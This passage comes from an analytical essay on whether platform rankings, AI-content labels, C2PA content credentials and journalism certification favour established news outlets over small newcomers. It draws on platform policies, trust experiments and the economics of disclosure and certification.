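| Google Merchant Center | AI tag in a product picture's metadata | The seller has to keep the tag |
| LinkedIn | Classifier, plus members' reports | Reach often shrinks to the author's own contacts |
| Snapchat Spotlight | The video is wholly AI-generated | No recommendation to people who don't follow the creator |
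| Instagram | An AI persona lacks its self-applied label | Reach may fall |
| YouTube | Self-disclosure of AI use | No limit on reach |

The headline of Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* overstates the trend, since three of the seven platforms only require disclosure and Reddit leaves the matter to individual communities. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful survey of 40 popular platforms, based on 2,518 pages of terms, help articles and company blogs scraped between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms had rules that explicitly mentioned AI content. Most of those rules either applied existing bans to AI material or dealt with labels, and none of the survey's six categories covers promoting content with a verified origin. The pages were collected before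 the 2026 changes, which added demotions and a filter for AI output.

When one of these systems flags an honest post by mistake, a newcomer can lose a much larger share of their audience than an established author. LinkedIn and Snapchat both leave a flagged post visible to the author's existing audience. Suppose a platform wrongly flags posts by two people. One has 50,000 followers and usually reaches 20,000 of them plus 10,000 strangers. The other has 40 followers and reaches 20 of them plus 1,000 strangers. The established author loses a third of the audience, while the newcomer loses 98%. Even a rule that ignores reputation can therefore protect incumbents, and LinkedIn's plan to verify more profiles and pages could add to this effect if verification ever affects reach.

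The incumbents on these feeds include large video channels as well as newspapers. In January 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels under its policy on inauthentic content, and Compare the Cloud put their combined following at 35 million subscribers. A crackdown on mass-produced video can take attention from very large accounts and make it available to smaller ones.

### Marking real pictures instead of fake ones

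Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, predicted in a post at the end of 2025 that platforms would identify AI content well at first but get worse at it as the imitations improved. He therefore favoured marking real media, with camera makers signing pictures at the moment of capture, because it would be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media" (quoted in Engadget's *Instagram chief*). He also wanted Instagram to show credibility signals about who is posting and to keep improving its ranking for originality.

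The argument that fakes become harder to detect as AI improves is strong for classifiers, which judge by appearance. It is weaker for watermarks, which don't become harder to read as pictures become more realistic. Watermarks fail when generators don't add them or people remove them. So the choice between marking fakes and marking real pictures depends less on how good AI gets than on how many companies cooperate, which both schemes require.

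Mosseri's three proposals would also have very different effects on the local reporter. A camera signature requires only that she own a recent phone. Ranking for originality ought to help her, because she took the pictures that others copy. Signals about who is posting could help or hurt her, depending on what counts as credibility. The technology writer Om Malik focused on these signals in *Who decides what's real in the age of AI?* on om.co, warning of a "trust graph" in which the platform puts "who" ahead of "what". Mosseri had said it was an overstatement that Instagram would become the arbiter of what is real, and he expected the robust proofs of capture to be industry-wide.

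Meta plans to label photographs and videos from Pixel phones as camera-captured on Instagram, based on their Content Credentials. If a feed later ranked posts with this label higher, it would favour people with newer phones.

A ranking boost for content credentials would currently apply to almost no content. IPTC's Metawatch crawler downloads pictures from news sites around the world and checks their metadata. In the run of 1 July 2026, reported in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) carried a C2PA manifest. Thirteen passed the checks, one had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network recompresses a picture, and one had an expired certificate.

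OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. IPTC's four were on its own website. The other 11 came from news outlets, about one in 620, and all were signed by an AI company or a maker of design software. None was signed by a camera maker or by the outlet that published it. The crawler did not read what the manifests declared, so the images signed by Adobe or Canva may be ordinary photographs that someone cropped. Those signed by OpenAI were very probably generated.

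The outlets with valid credentials included Kloop in Kyrgyzstan, The Astana Times in Kazakhstan, Le Pays in Chad and The Kathmandu Post in Nepal. The software they used had probably added the credentials automatically. If a search engine had rewarded every valid credential that day, it would have favoured a few outlets far from the centre of the news business, several of them because they had used an image generator. Critics' claim that credentials favour the big names is therefore still a forecast. That could change quickly once large publishers sign at scale, as France Télévisions has begun to do, and the crawler can't see credentials that a site strips before publication.

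### Certified standing and the older kind

Platforms have other ways to decide which sources to rank higher. Search engines have long inferred a source's standing from links, and journalists' organisations have more recently offered to certify it.

The best-developed certificate is the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), which the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders launched in 2019. An outlet assesses itself against 130 criteria about how openly and reliably it produces news, and publishes its answers in a transparency report. An outlet that wants the certificate has an outside auditor check those answers. The JTI goes further than IPTC's Verified News Publishers List, which confirms only that an outlet publishes journalistic news. But it still assesses how an outlet produces news, so an outlet's certification status doesn't show whether its stories are true.

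When 2,000 outlets in 119 countries had registered with the Journalism Trust Initiative, 600 had published a report and 100 had been certified. A ranking that boosted certified outlets would therefore have helped one registered outlet in twenty. The certified outlets included the large French broadcaster TF1, but also Afrikelles, which covers women's rights in Africa, and Ecuador Chequea, a fact-checking site. A third of the registered outlets were in Africa.

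It isn't clear from those numbers whether the other 1,900 were less reliable, less interested or short of time and money. Registrations later passed 2,600. At ten minutes a question, the self-assessment alone takes about 22 hours, more than half a week's work for one reporter in a newsroom of two, and the audit takes further time. An EU co-funded programme offers grants for the audits, which suggests that the price does put some outlets off. Certification may also help outlets raise money, because some donors, including the International Fund for Public Interest Media, consider it when they choose whom to support. That money could help a small outlet survive, provided it first got through the audit.

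According to the JTI, Microsoft's search engine Bing, the French newsstand app Cafeyn and an aggregator run by the European Broadcasting Union have built the standard into their algorithms. It is unclear how much weight Bing gives it. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Microsoft (2025) describes a "quality and credibility" score as central to Bing's ranking. The listed factors include the site's reputation, the tone of its content, how well it separates fact from opinion, and whether it reports first-hand, but not JTI certification. Microsoft also takes "trustworthiness indicators" from outside organisations, which may include the JTI.

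The reputation factor is the clearest official preference for incumbents on any of these pages. Microsoft says it depends on which other sites link to a page, and gives the example of a famous news site outscoring a "brand-new blog". The factor for first-hand reporting works in the opposite direction. Microsoft notes that an eyewitness account on a personal blog could have more authority than unsourced content elsewhere. In the flood example, the local site would score higher on originality but lower on reputation. Microsoft doesn't publish the weights in its description, so outsiders can't tell which factor would decide the order.

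Some of the preference is contractual. Microsoft has agreements with news publishers to place what it calls high-authority content prominently in relevant results, often in a news carousel at the top of the page. A site with two reporters is unlikely to have such an agreement, and having a credential would not get it one.

In 2025 Reporters Without Borders and more than 190 outlets asked the big platforms to follow Bing's example. Their open letter, described in the Journalism Trust Initiative's *RSF and over 190 media outlets worldwide urge tech giants*, called on companies to put the JTI signal into their algorithms and make certified outlets more visible. The signatories have an obvious interest in this, but the proposal has one advantage over link-based reputation. A new outlet can read the 130 criteria and work towards them, while there is no comparable set of steps for becoming well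 known. Whether a JTI boost would entrench incumbents depends largely on whether it replaced the old reputation factor or was added to it. Adding it would give an established outlet two advantages, while replacing the old factor might let some newcomers in.

### What happened when platforms turned up authority

Google, YouTube and Facebook have changed their rankings to give more weight to a source's standing. Measurements of the effects are patchy, and most come from the companies or from sites that dropped in the rankings.

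In April 2017 Ben Gomes, a vice-president of engineering at Google, announced changes to stop misleading pages from ranking well. By Google's count, about 0.25% of daily queries were returning offensive or clearly misleading content, and the company adjusted its signals to surface more authoritative pages. The World Socialist Web Site, a small left-wing publication, reported that its traffic from Google had fallen by about two-thirds within three months. It published estimates of smaller but still large falls for other left-leaning sites, including Democracy Now. These figures are suggestive at most, because an aggrieved site compiled them without a comparison group and they cover the quieter months after an election season. They also don't measure quality, so they can't show whether better pages replaced these sites, as Google intended.

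Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos audited the "Top Stories" box that Google shows above its ordinary results, using searches from late 2017. Twenty sources supplied more than half of the articles shown, and CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post alone supplied 23%. The results were concentrated, but the study has no earlier baseline for comparison, and these outlets also publish far more stories than most. In 2019 Google announced that it would keep original reporting in a prominent place for longer, which might help smaller outlets. Independent measurements of the change's effect on small publishers are lacking.

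YouTube reported in December 2019 that, for searches and recommendations about news events, high-authority channels supplied on average 93% of the videos in the top ten results. It also reported that viewing of authoritative news partners' channels had grown by 60% that year. Some of that growth would have happened anyway on a growing platform, and YouTube chose which figures to publish. *Algorithmic Extremism* (2020), an outside study by Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, mapped recommendations among several hundred political channels. Consistent with YouTube's figures, it found that the system favoured mainstream media and cable news over independent YouTubers. The study covered only recommendations to people who weren't logged in, so it misses what a regular viewer of an independent channel would be shown.

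That finding is about the closest this evidence comes to showing entrenchment. Recommendations moved towards established broadcasters because of who they were, and the preference lasted. It also drew viewers away from extreme channels, as the policy intended. The study doesn't separate good independent channels from bad ones, so it can't show how much of the loss fell on the good ones.

Facebook's experience shows why those two effects are hard to separate. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank news partly by how widely people trusted each source. Facebook surveyed users on whether they recognised a publication and how much they trusted it. The publication's score was the share of people who trusted it among those who recognised it.

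Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested crowdsourced trust ratings in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). In two experiments, 1,980 Americans rated 60 mainstream, hyperpartisan or fake outlets. Participants trusted the mainstream outlets far more, and their ratings, averaged so that Democrats and Republicans counted equally, correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. The ratings agreed much less closely with the fact-checkers' when Pennycook and Rand excluded people who didn't know an outlet, as Facebook did, though that choice looks considerate towards small outlets. People tend to distrust outlets they have never heard of, and that distrust accounted for much of the ratings' accuracy.

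An invented survey of 1,000 people about the three flood sites shows the difficulty.

| | Know it | Trust it | Score among those who know it | Score among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 900 | 540 | 60% | 54% |
| Local site | 20 | 16 | 80% | 1.6% |
| Fake site | 50 | 30 | 60% | 3% |

Facebook's method ranks the local site first, but a few devoted fans are enough for the fake site to tie with the newspaper. Counting everyone separates the newspaper from the fake site much better, but it ranks the honest, little-known local site below both.

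The mainstream outlets in Pennycook and Rand's experiments were mostly large national names, and the obscure ones were mostly bad, so unfamiliarity was an excellent sign of unreliability. A sample full of good county newspapers could give a different result, and that is the comparison small publishers care about. Facebook seems to have seen the problem, because ten days after Zuckerberg's announcement it said it would also favour local news, identifying local publishers by whether their readers clustered in one area. That test would suit the flood site, whose readers nearly all live along one river.

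The most direct evidence of what a stronger preference for higher-rated publishers does comes from Facebook. After the American election of November 2020, it temporarily gave more weight to "news ecosystem quality", its internal score for publishers' quality. The New York Times reported that CNN, NPR and the Times itself became much more visible, while hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less so. The publishers themselves had not changed over those few days, so the shift came from the new weighting.

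## Why a missing credential can count against a source

No large platform has announced that it will rank a picture lower for lacking a credential. An unsigned picture can still be at a disadvantage, because readers and ranking systems may treat a source's choice not to sign as a reason for distrust. Economists worked out this logic in the early 1980s for sellers who know more than their customers. It explains how a voluntary mark can become compulsory in practice.

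### How silence becomes bad news

On five hypothetical news sites, the shares of pictures that match their captions are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Readers know these figures but not which site each belongs to. A free certificate that nobody can fake now lets any site publish its true figure.

Readers assume that a site with no certificate is as good as the average uncertified site. With five sites, that average starts at 50%, and the two best sites certify because they are above it. The other three average 30%, so the 50% site certifies too. The last two average 20%, so the 30% site also certifies. Only the worst site has nothing to gain by certifying, and readers can infer from its missing certificate that it is at 10%.

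Economists call this unravelling. The classic sources are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. In this theory, buyers assume that anything a salesman holds back is unfavourable to the product. No rule forces the sites to certify, and the 30% site was better off before the certificate existed, when readers assumed it was average. It certifies only because readers would now think even less of it if it did not.

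The argument assumes a certificate that is free, impossible to forge and available to every site. Content Credentials are hard to forge, but they aren't free, and many honest sources have none. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye studied sources that have no evidence to show. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), he found that unravelling is incomplete if silence might mean that a source has no evidence rather than bad evidence.

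The local reporter's unsigned flood photograph, taken on an old phone, looks the same as one from which somebody has removed a credential. Readers won't suspect her as long as they think an old phone is a likely explanation. As phones that sign photographs become more common, that explanation becomes less convincing, even for people who still don't own such a phone.

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* also has its own model, which suits news. All the sources in it hold accurate observations, but some observations are older than others, and certifying them costs something. Sources with fresh observations pay to certify them, and sources with stale ones don't. A camera credential can record when someone took a picture, so a reader following a fast-moving flood might reasonably wonder whether an unsigned picture is from last year.

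### When signing costs something

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, considered what happens when disclosure has a price. In a simplified version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, readers value each source at the quality they expect, and certifying costs c points. If every source below some threshold t stays silent, readers value the silent ones at t/2. A source exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so:

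t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If the fee for proving quality is 10, sources with a quality below 20 stay silent. If the fee is 30, all sources below 60 stay silent, and readers value them all at 30. A source with a quality of 55 could prove it, but would have only 25 left after paying the fee, so it accepts the valuation of 30, well below its quality.

In this version, sources without a credential really are worse than those with one, so readers are partly right to suspect them. That holds only if every source pays the same price for a credential and gets the same reward for a given quality, and neither is true of news. Suppose a credential brings in two cents a year per reader and costs $1,000 a year to run. A newspaper with two million readers takes in $40,000 and signs. A local site with 5,000 readers takes in $100 and doesn't, however good its pictures are. With a fixed price, whether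 a source signs depends on its size, so readers who treat a missing credential as a sign of low quality will misjudge small sources.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that even when disclosure has a cost, all sources can end up disclosing if each one's information is worth at least that cost. The newspaper meets that condition but the local site doesn't, so the sources that stay silent would include many honest small ones.

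How carefully readers look at the mark also matters. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that when people take in disclosures imperfectly, every source discloses if the cost is low enough. Readers who can't judge a disclosure precisely rely partly on what they expect of disclosers in general, so even a weak source gains from joining them. Many people would see only the small "cr" pin on a signed picture and never open the details. If signing cost little, poor sources would have a reason to sign too, and the few that still didn't would look very bad.

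Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is good for society, and that the best policy is to subsidise sales without disclosure. Much of the reward for disclosing is a transfer from competitors. If the newspaper signs and takes visits from the local site, it gains roughly what the local site loses, but the money spent on signing is gone. Jovanovic warned that the result seems to depend on assuming that nobody can misrepresent anything. That isn't true of provenance, and credentials may benefit the public by exposing fakes. Still, wide adoption wouldn't prove that credentials were worth their cost, because newsrooms might sign only to avoid being among the few that hadn't.

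### Putting a number on the suspicion

A picture either has an accepted credential or it doesn't, so the effect of not having one can be worked out with simple probability.

Take 100 pictures in a feed, of which 60 are authentic and 40 are synthetic. Two of the synthetic ones, or 5%, carry a credential that the feed accepts as evidence of authenticity, perhaps because someone pointed a signing camera at a screen. If no authentic source signs, 60 of the 98 unsigned pictures are authentic, or 61%. If half of the authentic pictures are signed, 30 of the 68 unsigned ones are authentic, or 44%. At 90% adoption it is 6 out of 44, or 14%. The general formula is:

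P(authentic given unsigned) = p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of all items that are authentic, a is the share of authentic items that are signed, and f is the share of synthetic items with an accepted credential. The local reporter's pictures are as authentic at 14% as they were at 61%, because the figure fell only as a result of what other people did.

The formula also shows why a good reputation helps, because p can stand for how likely readers thought a particular source's pictures were to be authentic before they checked for a credential.

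| Authentic items that are signed | Unknown source, p = 60% | Fairly trusted source, p = 90% | Well-known newspaper, p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| Half | 44% | 83% | 98% |
| 90% | 14% | 49% | 91% |

If the newspaper never signs anything, its figure drops only from 99% to 91%, while the unknown source becomes almost worthless as evidence. This is the clearest way a missing credential can entrench incumbents, because the newspaper needs a credential least and can most easily pay for one. If readers knew that nearly all newspapers signed, they might expect this one to sign too, so the table probably slightly understates how much the newspaper loses by not signing.

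Comparing a small local site's pictures only with those from similar sites would help it. Suppose 90% of large outlets' authentic pictures are signed but only 10% of small local sites' are. If readers judge an unsigned local picture against other local pictures, and the other figures stay the same, its chance of being authentic is 59%. The chance falls to 14% only if they judge it against pictures from all sources.

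When very few authentic pictures are signed, a signed picture can be less likely to be authentic than an unsigned one. Suppose 60% of pictures are authentic, and 2% of authentic pictures but 5% of fakes have an accepted credential. A signed picture then has a 38% chance of being authentic, and an unsigned one 61%. In IPTC's July crawl of news sites, only 0.22% of images carried any manifest, so for now a reader can learn almost nothing from a missing one.

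When platforms strip metadata, they unintentionally protect people who don't sign their pictures. If 90% of authentic pictures were signed but half of all credentials disappeared in transit, a picture without a credential would have a 46% chance of being authentic, instead of 14% if no credentials were lost, because many of the pictures without a credential would have started with one. Publishers understandably want platforms to stop stripping credentials, but that would make a missing credential count much more heavily against a picture.

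### Whether readers draw the conclusion

This assumes that readers notice the mark, know that a source could have had it, and don't already have a firm opinion of the source. Most people can't currently meet the first two conditions. IPTC notes that users usually need a browser plugin to see Content Credentials, except on a few sites such as LinkedIn.

Even people who understand the situation may be too trusting. For *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which a sender with private information could reveal it to a receiver or keep quiet. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. News readers rarely get feedback, because they seldom find out whether an unsigned picture was real.

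A ranking model trained to predict which pictures will turn out to be fake differs from a human reader because it can get feedback on millions of pictures and read metadata that people never see. If unsigned pictures were fake more often, the model would learn to rank them lower, even if nobody wrote a rule about missing credentials. The theory of unravelling may therefore describe feeds better than the people who read them.

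The largest experiment on credentials supports the idea that signing helps, though modestly. Trattner and colleagues showed 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the United States previews of news articles from two outlets in their own country, one with high public trust and one with low (in Britain, BBC News and The Sun). Under each picture, participants saw no credential, a logo alone, a panel with details such as the source, date and place, or a full panel that also covered verification and edits.

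Participants then rated their trust in the outlet on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.91 without a credential. The logo added 0.13, the source details 0.29 and the full panel 0.50. In the United States, the logo alone made no difference. So a mark that people only glance at does little to raise trust, and most of the gain came from details that few people would open on a real site. The mock-ups also displayed these details prominently, which the researchers think probably strengthened the effect.

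Low-trust outlets gained slightly more, by about 0.05 points for each extra level of detail, or 0.16 points over three levels. The gap between the two kinds of outlet was about one point. This is some evidence that credentials narrow differences in trust, but all six outlets were established, and a low-trust newspaper that millions of people recognise isn't in the same position as a local site that nobody has heard of. Regular users of an outlet responded to the credentials a little more than other people did when judging how credible the pictures seemed, which slightly favours sources that already have an audience.

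The study also didn't measure what happens to an unsigned outlet when the one next to it has signed. Even if readers trusted the unsigned outlet as much as before, it would fall behind because the signed outlet's score went up.

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in Britain and the United States a mock social media feed and asked how accurate and trustworthy its pictures and videos were. The same people then rated the feed again with provenance information added. The added information helped them doubt deceptive items, especially composites of several images. But ratings fell when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, and some people stopped believing honest media.

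Feng and colleagues conclude that people confused the state of the record with the truth of the content. Three of the five researchers worked at the BBC or Adobe, both of which back the standard, so they had little reason to look for this result. It suggests that if the local site's reporter buys a signing phone but her editor crops the picture in software that doesn't support credentials, the picture could look worse than one that never had a credential.

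In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report for the research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) found this risk in C2PA's own design guidance. In one example, the display for an edit by an untrusted signer reads "something unknown or untrusted happened to the manifest". An election specialist who tested credentials on an observation mission warned that certificates missing from the approved list would trigger notices about "unknown" origin, which would confuse people and cause distrust. C2PA has grades for records that are intact but not fully trusted, partly to reduce this problem, but they help only if readers understand them.

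Experiments on negative marks, such as labels on AI output, are more numerous, and they are useful here because they test what people infer from a label and from its absence. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC page. Half, chosen at random, saw a line at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. Separate random draws chose the half who read an explanation of generative AI beforehand and the half who read a one-sided version of the article.

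The AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but not support for it, and didn't make people more worried about misinformation generally. Perceived accuracy fell less among people who had just read about generative AI. In mid-2024, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Part of the penalty for being labeled may therefore come from unfamiliarity and may shrink as people get used to it.

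Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) directly studied unlabelled items in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones. In each half, AI had made half of the images and people had made the rest. One group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. In the last group, a third of the posts were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

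The labels helped a little with their main target. For false claims with AI images, people correctly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made ones. The researchers also calculated sensitivity, a measure of how well people separate true claims from false ones:

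d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, and someone who guesses scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop was small and barely statistically significant, but the labels were meant to raise scores. Most participants who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms.

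One explanation is the implied truth effect, in which people assume that an item without a warning has passed a check. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this effect with misinformation warnings, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest another possibility, that AI labels distract people from older tricks such as real photographs with false captions. However, an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi on AI labels for headlines did not find the spillover that Höltervennhoff and colleagues did.

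If the labels are negative, the implied truth effect helps unsigned sources, both honest and dishonest. In the earlier feed of 60 authentic and 40 synthetic pictures, now without authenticity credentials, labelling a third of the synthetic ones raises the chance that an unlabelled picture is authentic from 60% to 69%. The local reporter benefits without doing anything, and so does the owner of the fake site whose bridge picture the platform missed.

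A labelling rate of one third is realistic. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 33% of deepfakes identified by experts carried a platform label. Even when test uploads carried standard provenance signals, the platforms labelled just 61% of them, and they commonly stripped the signals afterwards, so an unlabelled picture in these feeds may well be AI-made.

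If people read a missing warning as approval, they might also read a missing seal of authenticity as a warning. None of these experiments tested that by putting authenticity marks on some pictures and measuring belief in the unmarked ones beside them. The closest hint is a study of Airbnb profiles described in the EEG paper. Labelling a profile as AI-written reduced people's trust in it only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. Suspicion of unsigned pictures would probably also depend on people believing that the feed contained many fakes and that honest sources normally signed theirs.

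### Whether absence should be a warning

Some of the people building the system want a missing credential to count against content. In its July 2026 answers to publishers' questions, IPTC hopes that a missing credential will in future be "signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy. It was explaining why it doesn't matter much that people can remove C2PA metadata. If readers distrust unsigned pictures, a faker gains nothing by stripping the credential from an AI image. IPTC also expects audiences to become suspicious of content without provenance information as the signals become common.

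The argument about stripping is a good one because, as the earlier worked example showed, a ranking that only demotes content marked as AI-generated fails as soon as the fake site's owner removes the mark. Treating a missing credential as a warning closes that gap, but it puts the local reporter at a disadvantage. IPTC's members include publishers and broadcasters that can sign their content, and IPTC runs the list used to verify them, so it would naturally notice the benefit sooner than the harm.

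Microsoft is more cautious. Young and colleagues accept that secure provenance won't be possible in every case, and they call for research and agreement on display choices and media literacy so that people don't discredit legitimate media that lacks it. They also suggest that public checking tools show only high-confidence results. That would spare honest sources the alarming messages about broken records that misled people in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. But more authentic pictures would then appear with no result, which is harmless only if readers expect missing results to be common.

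Microsoft's advice seems right for now, when almost nothing is signed and it would be a mistake to suspect a picture for being unsigned. The advice gets harder to follow as adoption rises. At 90% adoption in the worked example, a reader who doubts an unsigned picture from an unknown source is right six times out of seven. Media literacy education can't change those odds, but it can encourage the reader to look for other evidence, such as the site's record or a second photograph of the same street.

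The software that orders the feed can detect that the flood photograph has no credential, whether the app displays a warning, a grey badge or nothing at all beside it. Better labels alone therefore wouldn't keep the missing credential from counting against the local reporter. That would take a decision about which signals the ranking may use.

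## What economic theory says certification does to newcomers

The fourth premise of the entrenchment claim is that newcomers gain too little from credentials to make up for the visibility they lose. Economists have found reasons both to doubt this and to believe it. A certifier, a body that vouches for a producer to people who can't check for themselves, can help an unknown source gain trust before it has had time to earn it. But if the certificate costs everyone the same, or if established producers decide how hard it is to get, certification can keep the unknown source out.

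### Good sellers that nobody recognises

The argument for certifiers goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). In its example, scaled up to dollars, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Owners know how good their own car is, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, so every car has to sell at the same price.

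At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. At $600, the average value to owners drops to $300, and buyers would pay only $450. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than p. No cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

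The same thing can happen in news. Suppose a reliable flood story is worth four cents to a reader, an invented one is worth nothing, and half of all stories are invented. Readers who can't tell the difference value any story at two cents. If reliable reporting costs three cents per reader, the honest site loses money and closes, while a site that invents stories at almost no cost stays open. Akerlof points out that the cost of dishonesty includes the loss of honest businesses as well as the harm to the people cheated.

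Akerlof also listed remedies that markets develop, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. Several favour large sellers. He observed that chain restaurants cluster along highways between cities, where few customers are local. The chain's hamburger is better than the average local restaurant's, so it is a sensible choice for a traveller, but people who live nearby can usually find somewhere they like more. Readers from outside the flooded county are like the travellers, and the national newspaper is like the chain. So even if a search engine ignores credentials, the local site is still at a disadvantage, because these readers will choose names they know.

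He also warned that the institutions that solve the trust problem are usually large, so "concentrations of power" can develop. Where investors had good reason to fear fraud, as in Indian industry, a firm could earn monopoly profits from its reputation for honesty.

A certificate could let the local site do without a famous name. Suppose readers think the unfamiliar local site has a 50% chance of being reliable and the newspaper a 95% chance. A certificate that proved reliability beyond doubt would raise their estimate by 50 percentage points for the local site and by only five for the newspaper. In economists' terms, certification and reputation are substitutes, because a source with less of one gains more from the other.

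### The same bill for a small site and a large one

That calculation leaves out the price. A source gains from a certificate only if

g × R > F

where R is its yearly revenue, g is the proportion by which the certificate raises that revenue, and F is the yearly cost of certificates, software and staff time. When a credential brought in two cents per reader for everyone, as in the earlier example, the local site was too small to sign. A newcomer may gain proportionally more than an incumbent, though. In this invented example, the credential raises the local site's revenue by 4% and the newspaper's by only 0.1%.

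| | Local site | National newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $100,000 | $200 million |
| Extra revenue from the credential | $4,000 | $200,000 |
| Gain or loss if it costs $3,000 | $1,000 gain | $197,000 gain |
| Gain or loss if it costs $5,000 | $1,000 loss | $195,000 gain |

If the credential costs $3,000, both sites sign, and the gap between them narrows because the local site's revenue grows by 1% after costs and the newspaper's by about 0.1%. If it costs $5,000, only the newspaper signs. The local site can't afford the credential, even though its value relative to revenue is 40 times as high for the local site as for the newspaper.

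A big newsroom would pay more than a small one to rebuild its publishing system. Even if the newspaper's bill were $100,000, it would still have the advantage. The argument holds as long as the cost grows more slowly than revenue.

The local site may not be able to carry on as before if it doesn't sign its content. In Creane, Jeitschko and Sim's model, certification can make the market for uncertified goods collapse, and most of the harm comes from such market effects rather than from spending on certificates.

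### Who sets the bar

Raising the cost of certification from $3,000 to $5,000 takes an extra thousandth of one percent of the newspaper's revenue and removes a competitor, the local site, from the certified group. If even a few of the local site's readers move to the newspaper, the newspaper profits from the stricter rule. It would have a reason to vote for the rule even if the extra requirements didn't help readers.

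Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) examines this problem for minimum standards, which bar anyone who falls short from selling. It shows that the deterioration Akerlof described is general in markets where buyers can't judge quality, and that a minimum standard sometimes makes people better off. But a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

Leland's minimum standard corresponds to an eligibility filter, while a boost is closer to a voluntary certificate. According to the Healthcare Economist blog, Leland thought certification would probably serve society better than licensing. Metzger reworked the model in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He confirmed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, and concluded that a lemons problem isn't enough to justify one. By the same reasoning, fake flood pictures don't by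 themselves justify a filter.

*Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In its model, information about practitioners' quality benefits society as a whole because it draws more skilled people into the profession, while a minimum standard harms society because it leaves fewer of them. Jonathan Berk, one of the economists behind the argument, told Stanford GSB (2018) that clients can lose even from accurate information, because prices already reflect the risk of hiring a charlatan and rise when that risk disappears. This price effect matters less for online news, where most readers pay nothing and would notice a loss of sources before a rise in price.

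How far Leland's warning applies depends on who sets the rules. It fits IPTC's verified list, since publishers are among IPTC's members. C2PA's steering committee is mostly technology companies, which gain when more people sign their content. Their conflict of interest concerns rival software makers, because a demanding conformance programme costs Adobe or Google very little but could seriously hinder a small developer.

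A certifier independent of the industry can cause a different problem by withholding information about quality. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modeled a monopoly certifier that chooses what to tell buyers to maximize its own profit. He found that in one class of markets it would reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and could still capture a large share of the value.

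In an extreme case, sellers' quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Before the certifier arrives, every seller gets 50, the average. The certifier then offers a "certified" mark to any seller who pays 49. Buyers assume that a seller without the mark has quality 0, by the same reasoning that makes silence suspicious when disclosure is voluntary. Every seller therefore pays, so certified sellers still average 50 and each keeps 1 after the fee. Buyers learn nothing about quality, and the certifier takes nearly all the money.

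Lizzeri's pass mark does not help an excellent newcomer stand out from the mediocre sellers who paid for the same mark. An established name can still stand out by reputation. A trusted credential resembles this pass mark for readers who see only the "cr" pin and not the details behind it.

His result assumes that quality is fixed. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) explains that a certifier has to reveal more when sellers decide how much to invest in quality, since otherwise they have no incentive to invest. In that setting, Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001) found that a certifier does raise quality, though by less than fully informed buyers would. News organisations choose how carefully they report, and C2PA charges no licence fee, so the extreme case is unlikely. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full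 disclosure, but the certificate authorities on C2PA's Trust List can't compete on disclosure, because they all sell certificates under the same standard and C2PA decides what it reveals.

### What a seller's badge was worth on eBay

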